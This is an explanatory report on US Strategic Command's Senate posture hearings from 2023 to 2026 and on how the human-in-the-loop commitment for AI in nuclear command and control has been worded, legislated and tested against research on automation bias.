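# US Strategic Command's Senate posture hearings and AI in nuclear command and control, 2023–2026

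## How posture hearings work and what nuclear command and control does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, command centers and procedures that connects the US president to the country's nuclear forces. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, runs it. Each spring the STRATCOM commander testifies to the Senate Armed Services Committee about the condition and needs of the nuclear force, and since 2023 that testimony has included statements about artificial intelligence. A prepared text, an answer to a senator and a section of a law commit people to different degrees, so how much a statement proves depends partly on where it appears.

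### The hearing and the defense bill

A posture hearing is a yearly hearing at which a military commander reports on the state of the command and its needs before Congress writes the defense bill. In his opening statement on March 26, 2025, Sen. Angus King of Maine, the senior minority member of the Strategic Forces Subcommittee, called that day's hearing "really a status report" and said it also covers where the command needs to be and what resources would get it there. His statement appears in the hearing's printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

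The hearing season starts when the President's budget request reaches Congress. The House and Senate armed services committees hear testimony on it from civilian and military leaders, and then each committee drafts and amends its own bill, according to the *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The two bills become one National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money, though the Congressional Research Service (2024) considers the NDAA a fairly reliable guide to what they will contain. A hearing in spring 2025 belongs to the fiscal year 2026 cycle, and President Trump signed that cycle's NDAA on December 18, 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

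Provisions are usually hard to trace to a particular answer at a hearing. In 2025 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then the STRATCOM commander, testified that a study was under way on the future of the aircraft from which crews can launch land-based missiles. The 2026 NDAA then held back some Air Force funds until the service reported how it planned to buy such a capability. The testimony may have influenced that provision, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it. Existing law also shapes what senators ask. In March 2025 Sen. Jack Reed asked Cotton about a reorganization of the bomber force that the previous year's NDAA had already blocked, pending a report that Congress had not yet received.

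The Strategic Forces Subcommittee held the 2025 hearing under Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the state where STRATCOM has its headquarters. Roger Wicker and Reed, the chairman and ranking member of the full committee, also took part. The full committee held the 2026 hearing, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). The commanders of STRATCOM and US Space Command (SPACECOM) testified in both years. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who is not part of the command, was among those who questioned Gen. Cotton. Wicker confused the two names and thanked "Senator Cotton" for his service when he meant the general, an error marked in the printed record.

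### What the different records are worth

The posture statement, a commander's written testimony, is the longest document the commander produces for the hearing. Committee rules in the Congressional Record (2025) require it at least 48 hours ahead, not counting weekends and holidays. Cotton's *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025) is more than 26 pages long, while his spoken opening was under 500 words. The written statement covers submarine suppliers, helicopters and plutonium production as well as NC3 and, briefly, AI.

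The posture statement is probably the best evidence of policy that a hearing produces. The command's staff has weeks to choose the wording, and there are signs that the White House checks it. *Statement of Lt Gen Douglas A. Schiess* (2026), which a Space Force general submitted to the House, has "OMB Adjudicated" in its file name, and OMB is the President's budget office. If STRATCOM's statements go through the same review, which seems likely, a sentence in one of them has more than the commander's own authority behind it. But the statement is still testimony, and a later commander can drop the sentence without breaking any law.

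The open session provides less information than its prominence suggests. In March 2025 it lasted 74 minutes, with nine senators present, two witnesses and questions in five-minute rounds. Bombers, a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, radio spectrum and the planned Golden Dome missile shield took up most of that time. Unscripted answers show what a commander understands and is ready to defend in person, but they can be loosely worded. Witnesses at legislative hearings rarely testify under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Armed Services Committee rules let an unsworn witness correct small grammatical errors in the transcript but not change the substance. If no senator asks about a subject, that means little, because the most likely reason is that each had only five minutes.

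After the open session, the senators and generals moved to a classified one. Fischer had said in her opening remarks that in the closed session she would hear how STRATCOM planned to manage the risk from delayed weapons programs. Committee rules keep closed testimony secret unless a majority votes to release it, so the public record on a subject as sensitive as NC3 is deliberately incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell how much is missing.

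Senators can also send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. Elizabeth Warren and Jacky Rosen, subcommittee members whom the transcript does not list as present, both did so. At their best, the written answers are considered replies to precise questions and the most exact record available, but some are boilerplate. Cotton gave a substantive answer about the end of arms control with Russia. To each of Warren's nine questions about Golden Dome, he gave nearly the same reply, that STRATCOM was not leading the effort and he deferred to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

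The printed volume comes last and gathers the transcript, the written answers and, in principle, the posture statements. S. Hrg. 119-75, Part 7, contains the March 2025 hearing and two hearings from that May. The Government Publishing Office issued it in 2026. The volume's online text version replaces each commander's posture statement with a notice that graphics are not available. The statements are separate files on the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing page, *To receive testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025), so a search of the volume's text alone will miss most of what Cotton submitted.

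### Two commands, one system

STRATCOM has six assigned jobs: strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, running the NC3 enterprise, operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, global strike and missile threat assessment. It replaced the Air Force's Strategic Air Command in 1992, and about 41,000 people work for it. No one person was in charge of NC3 as a whole until 2018, when Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the STRATCOM commander its single operational commander.

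The commander sets requirements for NC3, but the Air Force, Navy and Space Force buy and maintain most of the equipment from their own budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on STRATCOM. Cotton told Reed that one Air Force command supplied 68 percent of his NC3 capability. The commander also does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Gen. John Hyten, an earlier commander, told senators at his confirmation hearing that his job would be to give advice, and that the authority to order a launch lay with the President.

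SPACECOM is responsible for military operations from 100 kilometers above sea level outward. Its work includes managing sensors and satellite communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command. The Space Force, a separate armed service, trains and equips many of its people. In 2023, SPACECOM took over missile defense from STRATCOM. STRATCOM and US Northern Command kept the job of judging whether North America is under attack, according to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM Assumes Missile Defense Mission* (2023).

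STRATCOM depends on satellites that SPACECOM is responsible for, which is a good reason to question the two commanders together. Gen. Stephen Whiting, the SPACECOM commander, told Reed that the satellites for nuclear communications were among the few the military had to design for itself, because the commercial market could not easily replicate them.

### Detect, Decide, Direct

By one common estimate, NC3 consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement these systems have to satisfy: a presidential launch order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. The two demands are in tension because most things that make a launch easier also make a mistaken launch easier.

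In his 2025 statement, Cotton divided the enterprise into three parts. *Detect* covers the ground radars, satellites and intelligence sources that provide warning, assess an attack and report the status of friendly forces. *Decide* covers the ground, airborne and space systems that give the President, advisers and commanders "sufficient time to consider options". *Direct* covers the systems that carry the decision to the forces under all conditions. Cotton presented this division as a way to assess and modernize equipment, but it also works as a rough outline of what happens in a crisis.

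An intercontinental ballistic missile launched from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority. A missile launched from a submarine close to the US coast might take half as long.

Within minutes of liftoff, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of the rocket motor. Once the motor burns out, the missile coasts, and large ground radars, including ones in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, track it along the middle of its path. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system then combines the satellite and radar data. Its central rule, "dual phenomenology", is that the assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, here infrared light and radar. A fault or an effect of sunlight that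 produced a false satellite reading would be unlikely to produce a false radar reading at the same moment. Confirmation has to wait until the missile comes within the radars' view.

If the warning is judged credible, the Decide stage begins, and the President joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs chairman and other senior officers. This stage runs through the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and STRATCOM's operations center in Nebraska, with the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, as a flying command post in case the ground centers are destroyed. The officers describe the attack and set out the options. A military aide who stays near the President carries a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans, and if time allows, the President can ask STRATCOM to draw up a different plan. The President needs nobody's agreement to order a strike, and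 neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

To order a nuclear strike, the President reads out identifying codes from a personal card and passes the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. The "direct" function begins when STRATCOM turns the order into emergency action messages, the coded instructions that go to missile crews, bombers and submarines. These travel by land line, radio and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which the military hardened to work during a nuclear war. Submarines are the hardest to reach. The Navy relays orders to them through fixed radio transmitters and the E-6B, a modified Boeing 707 that can also launch land-based missiles if their control centers are lost.

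All of this has to happen within the half hour if the United States is to launch before the incoming missile lands. The mechanical and administrative steps use up much of that time, and by some analysts' estimates the President would have under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. The Congressional Research Service gives no separate figure for the submarine case, in which the President would have even less time.

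The 10-minute figure applies if the President chooses to fire under attack, but the President may also choose to wait. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers can take off early and be recalled. Critics of prompt launch point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war had a president acted on it. Giving up the prompt option would force a president to wait for better information. Defenders of the prompt option answer that nothing compels a president to use it, that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Their second argument requires a president to make a difficult judgment in under ten minutes, and it depends heavily on accurate information from the Detect stage.

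This is why commanders talk so much about time. Cotton told Sen. Mike Rounds that losing early detection "takes away decision space", meaning that each minute of warning lost leaves the President one minute less to decide. Shortening any step before the decision, or transmitting the order faster, gives the President more time. The need to save time creates the pressure to automate. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must act before the process moves to its next critical step.

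### Old aircraft, newer satellites

Cotton wrote in 2025 that the country relied on "aging NC3 systems with a no-fail mission" and would have to sustain them until replacements arrived. The table lists the main systems, using dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 and from Cortino and Murphy. Several serve more than one stage, so their placement is approximate.

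| Stage | In service | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | SBIRS infrared satellites, deployed from 2011 | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites; first launch slipped to 2026, polar satellites due in 2028 |
| Detect | PAVE PAWS, PARCS and COBRA DANE warning radars | Periodic upgrades |
| Decide | E-4B command post, from a 1970s aircraft | E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center, operational in the mid to late 2030s |
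| Direct | E-6B relay and launch-control aircraft, first delivered in 1989 | E-130J for the submarine relay; a separate "Looking Glass-Next" program for the other missions |
| Direct | AEHF satellites, first launched in 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites |

"Aging" describes some systems in the table much better than others. The communications and warning satellites are about fifteen years old and replaced equipment from the 1980s and 1970s. The aircraft are much older, and their successors are slow to arrive. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* reports that an Air Force official told senators the first new command post should reach Nebraska in the early 2030s. The Navy is extending the life of the E-6B to fiscal year 2038. Cotton's list of priorities also included two less visible items, the radio transmitter sites for submarines and the security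 of data in cyberspace.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. That is about a sixth of the $946 billion it expected the country to spend on nuclear forces over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on those forces includes the $946 billion total.

New equipment also brings different risks. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon is moving NC3 communications onto internet-like networks and digital services that it may not have tested for every condition of a nuclear war. An old telephone line has few features for an intruder to exploit. Since 2018 the STRATCOM commander has been responsible for both the old systems, which are still in use, and the new ones the services are building.

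## The 2023 and 2024 hearings and the origin of the human-in-the-loop promise

The promise to keep a human in the loop comes from one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" in every case, and the commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" that the President makes about beginning or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence doesn't mention AI and would also apply to simpler automatic devices, such as a timer or a tripwire.

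"Executing" is easier to interpret than "informing". It covers the Direct stage, when people must take part in verifying the President's decision, passing it on and carrying it out. "Informing" extends back to the Detect stage, where machines already do much of the work. Software picks out the heat of a rocket motor from the background and combines satellite and radar data before an officer judges the result. So the review can't mean that a person performs every step, and its meaning depends largely on which steps count as "critical", a word it doesn't define. A loose reading would require only that an officer judge a warning credible before the President joins the emergency conference, while a strict one would also require someone to check the data the software discarded.

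The promise was also only policy. A new administration could replace the review without asking Congress, which had not written the sentence into law.

### The 2023 hearing and the bill against autonomous launch

Gen. Cotton first testified as STRATCOM commander on March 9, 2023, in the fiscal year 2024 cycle, about three months after taking command. Gen. James Dickinson, then the SPACECOM commander, testified with him. Sen. Reed, then chair of the full committee, opened with Russia, which had just suspended its participation in the New START arms control treaty. He also wanted to know what gaps had appeared since SPACECOM separated from STRATCOM in 2019, according to U.S. Space Command's *Senate Armed Services Committee Holds Hearing on Fiscal Year 2024 Space Command* (2023).

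*Fiscal Year 2024 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Dickinson, 2023) gave senators a long account of foreign threats that did not mention AI. It described missiles, lasers, jammers and cyberattacks, some of which bear directly on NC3. In 2021 China had launched an intercontinental missile on a partly orbital path with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which Dickinson thought could challenge missile-warning systems. In February 2022 Russian hackers had disabled satellite terminals in Ukraine and tens of thousands more elsewhere in Europe. The number of trackable pieces of space debris had also risen, from roughly 25,000 in 2019 to more than 40,600. Cotton later argued for AI by citing the same pressures of growing threats, insecure networks and more data than people can sort.

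Seven weeks after the hearing, Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Rep. Ted Lieu of California introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapons system "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The sponsors said it would put the Pentagon's existing policy into law.

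The bill would have put only part of that policy into law. It covered targeting and launch but left out most of what the review calls informing the President. It would not have banned software whose poor summary of warning data misled a president into ordering a strike. But its limits would have had legal force, so an official who spent money on a forbidden system would have broken the law.

Nobody in the Pentagon seems to have been proposing in 2023 to do what the bill prohibited. That isn't much of an argument against the bill, since a ban disrupts least when no program depends on what it forbids. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

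### Two hours in February 2024

Cotton returned to the full committee on February 29, 2024, with Gen. Whiting, who had replaced Dickinson. The cover of the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2024), has the fiscal year misprinted as 2024. The first page correctly has 2025. Anyone who relies on the cover could confuse this hearing with the one from March 2023.

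Eighteen senators asked questions over two hours, but neither they nor the two generals mentioned AI or machine learning. Sen. Warren, a cosponsor of Markey's bill, used her time to ask about the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman land-based missile, whose estimated cost had risen from about $95 billion to $132 billion. Other senators asked about submarine construction, China's arsenal and new engines for the B-52. Sen. Mark Kelly asked about traveling-wave tubes, a satellite component.

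Fischer came close to asking about AI, without using the term, when she asked Cotton how STRATCOM was working with the Pentagon's acquisition and research offices to bring new technologies into NC3. Cotton's answer was about management and named no technology. He told her that the first priority was to make sure the existing system could "fight through" an attack, and the next was the medium term. He said he had built closer relations with the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, and with its research chief, a relationship that had been missing before. Together they had produced a plan and presented it to the deputy defense secretary the previous summer, with the armed services present. The services now had milestones for measuring their progress.

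Later, Sen. Markwayne Mullin asked what the "next technological frontier" was for protecting electronic communications and weapons. Cotton mentioned protective systems but talked mostly about training people to work through jamming. Whiting suggested laser communications and, when Mullin brought up quantum-based methods, agreed that they might help. Both generals were willing to discuss new technology in public, so reluctance to do so doesn't explain why AI never came up.

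The written testimony is more telling because it did not have to fit into five minutes. *Statement of Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2024) is 24 pages long and does not mention AI or machine learning. The closest he came was a sentence that called working with government, industry and universities vital for "safely integrating new technologies into our NC3 architecture". He cited the Nuclear Posture Review twice, once on chemical and biological weapons and once on the factories and laboratories that maintain warheads, but did not cite its sentence on the human in the loop.

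He described NC3 as equipment in three layers: satellites in space, command aircraft in the air, and message and conferencing systems on the ground. A year later he divided it by function, into Detect, Decide and Direct. The older scheme had no obvious place for software that helps people interpret information, because such software doesn't belong to any one layer. That may be partly why AI was absent, though it is at least as likely that the command didn't consider AI one of its main needs for fiscal year 2025.

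Whiting's case to the committee likewise rested on the growth of Chinese and Russian forces. The survey of threats in *Fiscal Year 2025 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2024) does not include AI. He reported that China had more than 359 intelligence satellites, over three times as many as in 2018, and that it was testing glide vehicles meant to defeat traditional missile warning.

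The transcript covers only the open session and does not include questions for the record. Sen. Tim Kaine submitted one during the hearing, on cooperation with commercial space companies, and Whiting promised Sen. Mazie Hirono a written answer on missile defense for Hawaii, but neither concerned AI. Senators may have heard more in private, since Cotton had briefed the subcommittee on his NC3 plan earlier that week and a classified session followed the open one. The hearing suggests that STRATCOM had not yet made AI part of its public case to Congress in early 2024, but it reveals little about what the command was doing with AI at the time.

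### Cotton's case for AI

Eight months later, in October 2024, Cotton made that case in Omaha at the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System Conference, a meeting about the computer systems that military intelligence depends on. The fullest account is Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

He based his case for AI on the condition of NC3, which faced growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and greater exposure to cyberattack. He said AI could inform commanders "faster and more efficiently" and give leaders more decision space. He also thought it could automate data collection, speed up sharing with allies and help combine conventional with nuclear forces. Before he applied the phrase "decision space" to AI in October, he had used it in his February statement for a benefit of conventional hypersonic missiles,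 which might give a president an option short of nuclear use.

Whether AI adds decision time depends on how much checking its output needs. Suppose sorting the warning data takes officers three minutes and software can do it in one. The President gains two minutes if the officers pass the result straight on. If they spend those two minutes checking it, the President may get a better answer but no extra time. If they skip the check because the software is usually right, they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person is in the loop in all three cases. Cotton's argument is strongest for work that officers can do in advance and have time to check, such as tracking foreign missile units over weeks, and weakest in the last half hour, when the President most needs the time.

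Cotton told the conference that AI would improve decisions, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." Commanders, he said, must always keep "a human decision in the loop". This is a narrower promise than the one in the 2022 review. Cotton's rule would allow a program to recommend one strike option and make the others hard to find, as long as the President made the choice. The review's wording would also require a person to take part in preparing the options, at least if that counts as a critical action. One speech doesn't establish a change of policy, and Cotton may only have been abbreviating. But people repeat his shorter version, which leaves out human involvement in preparing the options, the part of the promise that AI is most likely to make difficult to keep.

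Cotton also argued that keeping a human decision in the loop would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and preserve the American edge, presumably because officers and politicians will accept such systems more readily if a person stays in charge. This is an unusual argument for human control, which most of its defenders present as a limit on AI.

Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the risks as misplaced trust in AI, data poisoned by an enemy, and inaccurate algorithms. Cotton added others in his speech, calling for research into the "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

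A cascade happens when one model's error becomes another model's input. NC3 is particularly exposed to this because its warning system relies on satellites and radars making independent mistakes. If the same model processed both streams of data, a single fault could make a false attack appear in both, and their agreement would no longer be strong evidence of a real attack.

Indirect integration is harder to notice. An intelligence analyst might use an AI summary of reports on Russian submarines. The summary might exaggerate, the analyst's note might make a warning officer more suspicious, and that officer might be quicker to believe an ambiguous radar track. Nobody has connected AI to NC3, and a person is involved at every step. A rule about who gives the launch order would not help, but a rule about "informing" might if somebody in the Pentagon were responsible for tracing where the information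 came from.

The speech is weaker evidence of policy than a posture statement, because Cotton was not reporting to Congress and could speak more freely. But it came first, and in it he discussed what could go wrong more frankly than he had with senators in open session that February.

### Lima and the defense bill

On November 16, 2024, President Biden met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Lima. According to the White House account, the two affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments had never made such a statement together.

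The sentence on human control covers only the decision itself, so it would allow almost any use of AI in warning, planning or communications. The leaders signed no treaty, and they did not define human control or arrange for either side to check on the other. Checking would be very difficult because an inspector would need to see software that both countries keep among their closest secrets. The timing was good, though, because a government can rule out automation more easily while it is still building a system than after its officers depend on it. In February, Reed had told his committee that China was completing its own NC3 system. The statement also gave American officials a commitment to hold China to, if only in argument.

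Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 NDAA, which Biden signed on December 23, 2024. The section provides that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things to protect: the way weapons systems function, the validation of messages from those in command, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions".

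A positive action is something a person does, not something a person fails to stop. Requiring one rules out, at least in principle, a system that would launch unless an officer objected in time. The 2022 phrase "in the loop" is less exact on this point. The section also adds a mention of validation, which covers the danger that a crew might accept a false order, or reject a real one, because software misjudged its authenticity. However, the section applies its human-action principle to executing decisions and, like the Markey bill, leaves out informing them.

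Section 1638 is law, but it doesn't bind anyone in the way the Markey bill would have, because it uses the word "should" and neither cuts off money nor sets a penalty. Its practical value is that a senator can quote it to a commander, and a new administration can't withdraw it by issuing a new posture review. At the end of 2024, the promise about informing the President lacked that protection because it still rested on executive policy. The White House had repeated the promise that October in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued with a presidential memorandum on AI. The framework applied the promise directly to AI by forbidding agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing the President's nuclear decisions or carrying them out. A later president could withdraw the framework, like the 2022 review,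 without asking Congress. The wording reappeared in 2025, and later defense bills addressed the subject again.

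## The March 2025 hearing and Gen. Cotton's written statement on AI

On March 26, 2025, Gen. Cotton made the full promise to the Senate on page 17 of the posture statement he submitted to the Strategic Forces Subcommittee. His statement a year earlier had not mentioned AI. The new passage is a little over 200 words long and contains nearly everything about AI in NC3 that entered the public record through the hearing.

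It is also easy to miss because even the Senate Armed Services Committee's PDF of S. Hrg. 119-75, Part 7, which includes Cotton's statement on pages 7 to 33, has no searchable text on those pages. U.S. Strategic Command (2025) published a transcript of the open session, which labels the general "A. Cotton" to distinguish him from Senator Cotton.

### Page 17

The first use of AI Cotton described was network defense. STRATCOM was leading the Pentagon's work to detect intruders in NC3 networks and stop them from gaining access or shutting down a service. He wanted "tailored incorporation" of AI, machine learning and data analytics so that defenders could see what was happening and respond in time. This is a modest use, since such software looks for unusual traffic among far more messages than a person could read. But it could still affect a nuclear decision, because a tool that cut off a healthy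 link whose traffic looked hostile might delay a warning or an order.

Cotton then turned to the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered and STRATCOM leads. The pilot is meant to give NC3 one standards-based way to monitor security on any hardware, from single sites and platforms up to the whole enterprise. Cotton put it under a heading that included AI, but he did not write that the pilot uses AI. It probably matters for AI anyway, because a model that detects intruders needs consistent data from every site, and NC3 equipment comes from several decades.

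The statement's broadest sentence about AI says that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making." It describes future use and doesn't specify which decisions. Cotton's November 2024 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a better idea of what he had in mind. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes the talk at length. Cotton said that after hearing what a president wanted done, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help sorting surveillance products and tracking the status of his forces. He said STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

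Cutting the time needed to draw up a plan from hours to minutes could make new plans usable during an attack, when a president may have less than ten minutes to choose. Cotton described this as planning, not decision-making, but preparing options is part of "informing" the decision.

The rest of the passage suggests that STRATCOM was still some way from doing this. Cotton wrote that the command "requires data scientists" with AI expertise who can work at several levels of classification. He also saw "opportunities" in digital engineering, which means designing and testing equipment as detailed computer models, to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. In October 2024 he had told the Omaha conference that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled decision support tools, but in the statement he named no tool in service, no budget and no test standard. He reported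 that STRATCOM had published three documents on NC3 requirements in the past year and expected to publish six more in fiscal year 2025. A test standard for AI might belong in one of those, but he described their subjects as interoperability, adaptability and assured command and control.

Cotton finished by committing to keep AI "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" and to keep a human in the loop, the latter in almost exactly the words of the 2022 review. Accountability here presumably means that an officer who acts on bad software output is still responsible for the result. The human-in-the-loop sentence is notable mainly for its timing. President Trump had taken office two months earlier, and Cotton was repeating Biden-era wording to Congress, including the word "informing", which his own shorter version in Omaha had left out. If the White House budget office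 reviewed the text, the new administration let the sentence stand, which is decent evidence of continuity. But the staff may also have copied an approved sentence without anyone thinking hard about it.

### What the senators asked

Neither the generals nor any of the nine senators mentioned AI in the open session, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record. Fischer again came closest, asking in her opening remarks for an update on the NC3 roadmap and about how "emerging technologies" could produce more dynamic space systems. Her later questions covered deterrence strategy, bombers, the sea-launched cruise missile and radio spectrum. Cotton spent much of his time arguing for 145 B-21 bombers, rather than the planned minimum of 100, and for getting the cruise missile to sea before its 2034 deadline.

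The Senate Armed Services Committee had shown interest in AI the day before, when its Cybersecurity Subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cyber capabilities (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). Members of the Strategic Forces Subcommittee may have thought of AI as someone else's subject, or few of them may have read as far as page 17 of Gen. Cotton's written statement.

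King asked about cuts to civilian staff, who made up about 65 percent of Cotton's headquarters. Cotton answered that he was under a hiring freeze and could apply for waivers. STRATCOM had told Congress in writing that it required data scientists, but the freeze limited its ability to hire them. Nobody at the hearing made that connection, and no senator asked whether STRATCOM had sought waivers for those jobs.

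Only one of the 31 written questions mentions AI, and it is about whether warheads would work, not how a president decides to use them. In question 20, Rosen asked how far AI in weapons design, new plutonium cores and an upgraded underground laboratory in Nevada would increase certainty about how warheads perform. Cotton deferred to the design experts at the national laboratories. Warren, who had cosponsored the 2023 bill against autonomous launch, sent 18 of the questions, none about AI.

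Sen. Kelly asked the last nine questions, which covered Golden Dome, satellites, the triad, commercial partners and hypersonic weapons. In question 29 he observed that hypersonic weapons can reduce the margin for error and the time to respond, and asked Cotton what risks they posed to deterrence. The printed answer repeats, word for word, Gen. Whiting's reply to question 28, which was about commercial technology. This looks like a clerical mistake, but it leaves the volume with no answer from Cotton to the written question closest to the subject of decision time.

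Whiting's posture statement, *Fiscal Year 2026 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (2025), doesn't mention AI or machine learning either, though it covered missile warning, the satellites behind NC3 and the faster command networks he wanted by 2027, where AI could plausibly have come up. It would therefore be wrong to cite the hearing as one where the military's space and nuclear commanders jointly argued for AI, since only Cotton did so, on one page. A search of the volume's text for "artificial intelligence" finds Rosen's question and a remark by King in May that he had used AI that morning to compare the size of Israel with New Jersey, but not Cotton's promise.

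### An AI tool that ranks missile warnings

The word "critical" determines whether page 17 places any real limit on the Pentagon, but Cotton left it undefined, as the 2022 review had. Suppose, for example, that STRATCOM adopts software that ranks the heat sources satellites report by how likely each is to be a missile attack.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. A good argument for such tools is that more accurate warning would mean fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a missed attack makes a first strike more likely to succeed.

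Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellites report 10,000 harmless heat sources a year and the tool wrongly gives its top rank to one in a thousand of them, producing ten false alarms a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 percent, and that the tool would never miss one. There would then be about a thousand false alarms for every real attack, and an officer who believed the top rank would almost always be wrong.

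Adding a radar that always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms one in a thousand of the tool's false alarms reduces the false alarms that pass both tests to one a century. Real attacks are assumed to occur at the same rate, so a warning that passes both tests has an even chance of being real. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the radar. Some of it is lost if the tool has already used the radar data in its ranking, or if the officer sees "attack" on the screen before interpreting an ambiguous radar track.

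The promise holds in this case only if an officer examines the satellite and radar evidence separately from the ranking, preferably before seeing the ranking, and the process waits for the officer's judgment. The officer must be able to answer "unclear", and that answer must reach the President unchanged. Whoever briefs the President should also say that software produced the ranking and how often it has been wrong.

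Someone also has to check the heat sources that the tool ranks lowest, because if it ranked a real attack as harmless, no officer would have a reason to act and the President would not be informed. A person could glance at every heat source if there were 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day. With a million a year, people could only check samples, and keeping the promise would depend mostly on the tool.

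An officer could also press "confirm" a few seconds after the ranking appears, and page 17 would allow this if the Pentagon treats only the final confirmation as critical. A more useful definition would count an action as critical if a mistake in it could change what the President believes about the attack or the options. Ranking warnings would then clearly qualify, and so would the planning help Cotton described in November 2024.

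### Would officers check the ranking?

The main objection is automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, from a test of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages are based on trials that include ones in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated by the study's statistical model, was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

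Future officers under severe time pressure mostly resisted bad advice, which is encouraging. But the comparison used only the easier rounds, in which cadets could check the aircraft against a printed guide. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to act because a system raised no alarm, so it provides no evidence about attacks at the bottom of the list.

People do much worse when they cannot check the AI's advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about obscure visual details in films and could decline to answer. The AI advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, 44 percent of responses were "I don't know" without AI, compared with 3 percent when people could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from about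 30 points to 76 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 percent to 10. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones only partly helped. When the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as a ranking would, people with money at stake declined to answer 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without AI.

AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in a film trivia task at ten cents a question. A warning center is a very different setting, and trained officers would surely take more care, but "I don't know" may be the most valuable thing a warning officer can say. Expertise seems to help only somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors who saw a wrong AI label were also wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for lay participants.

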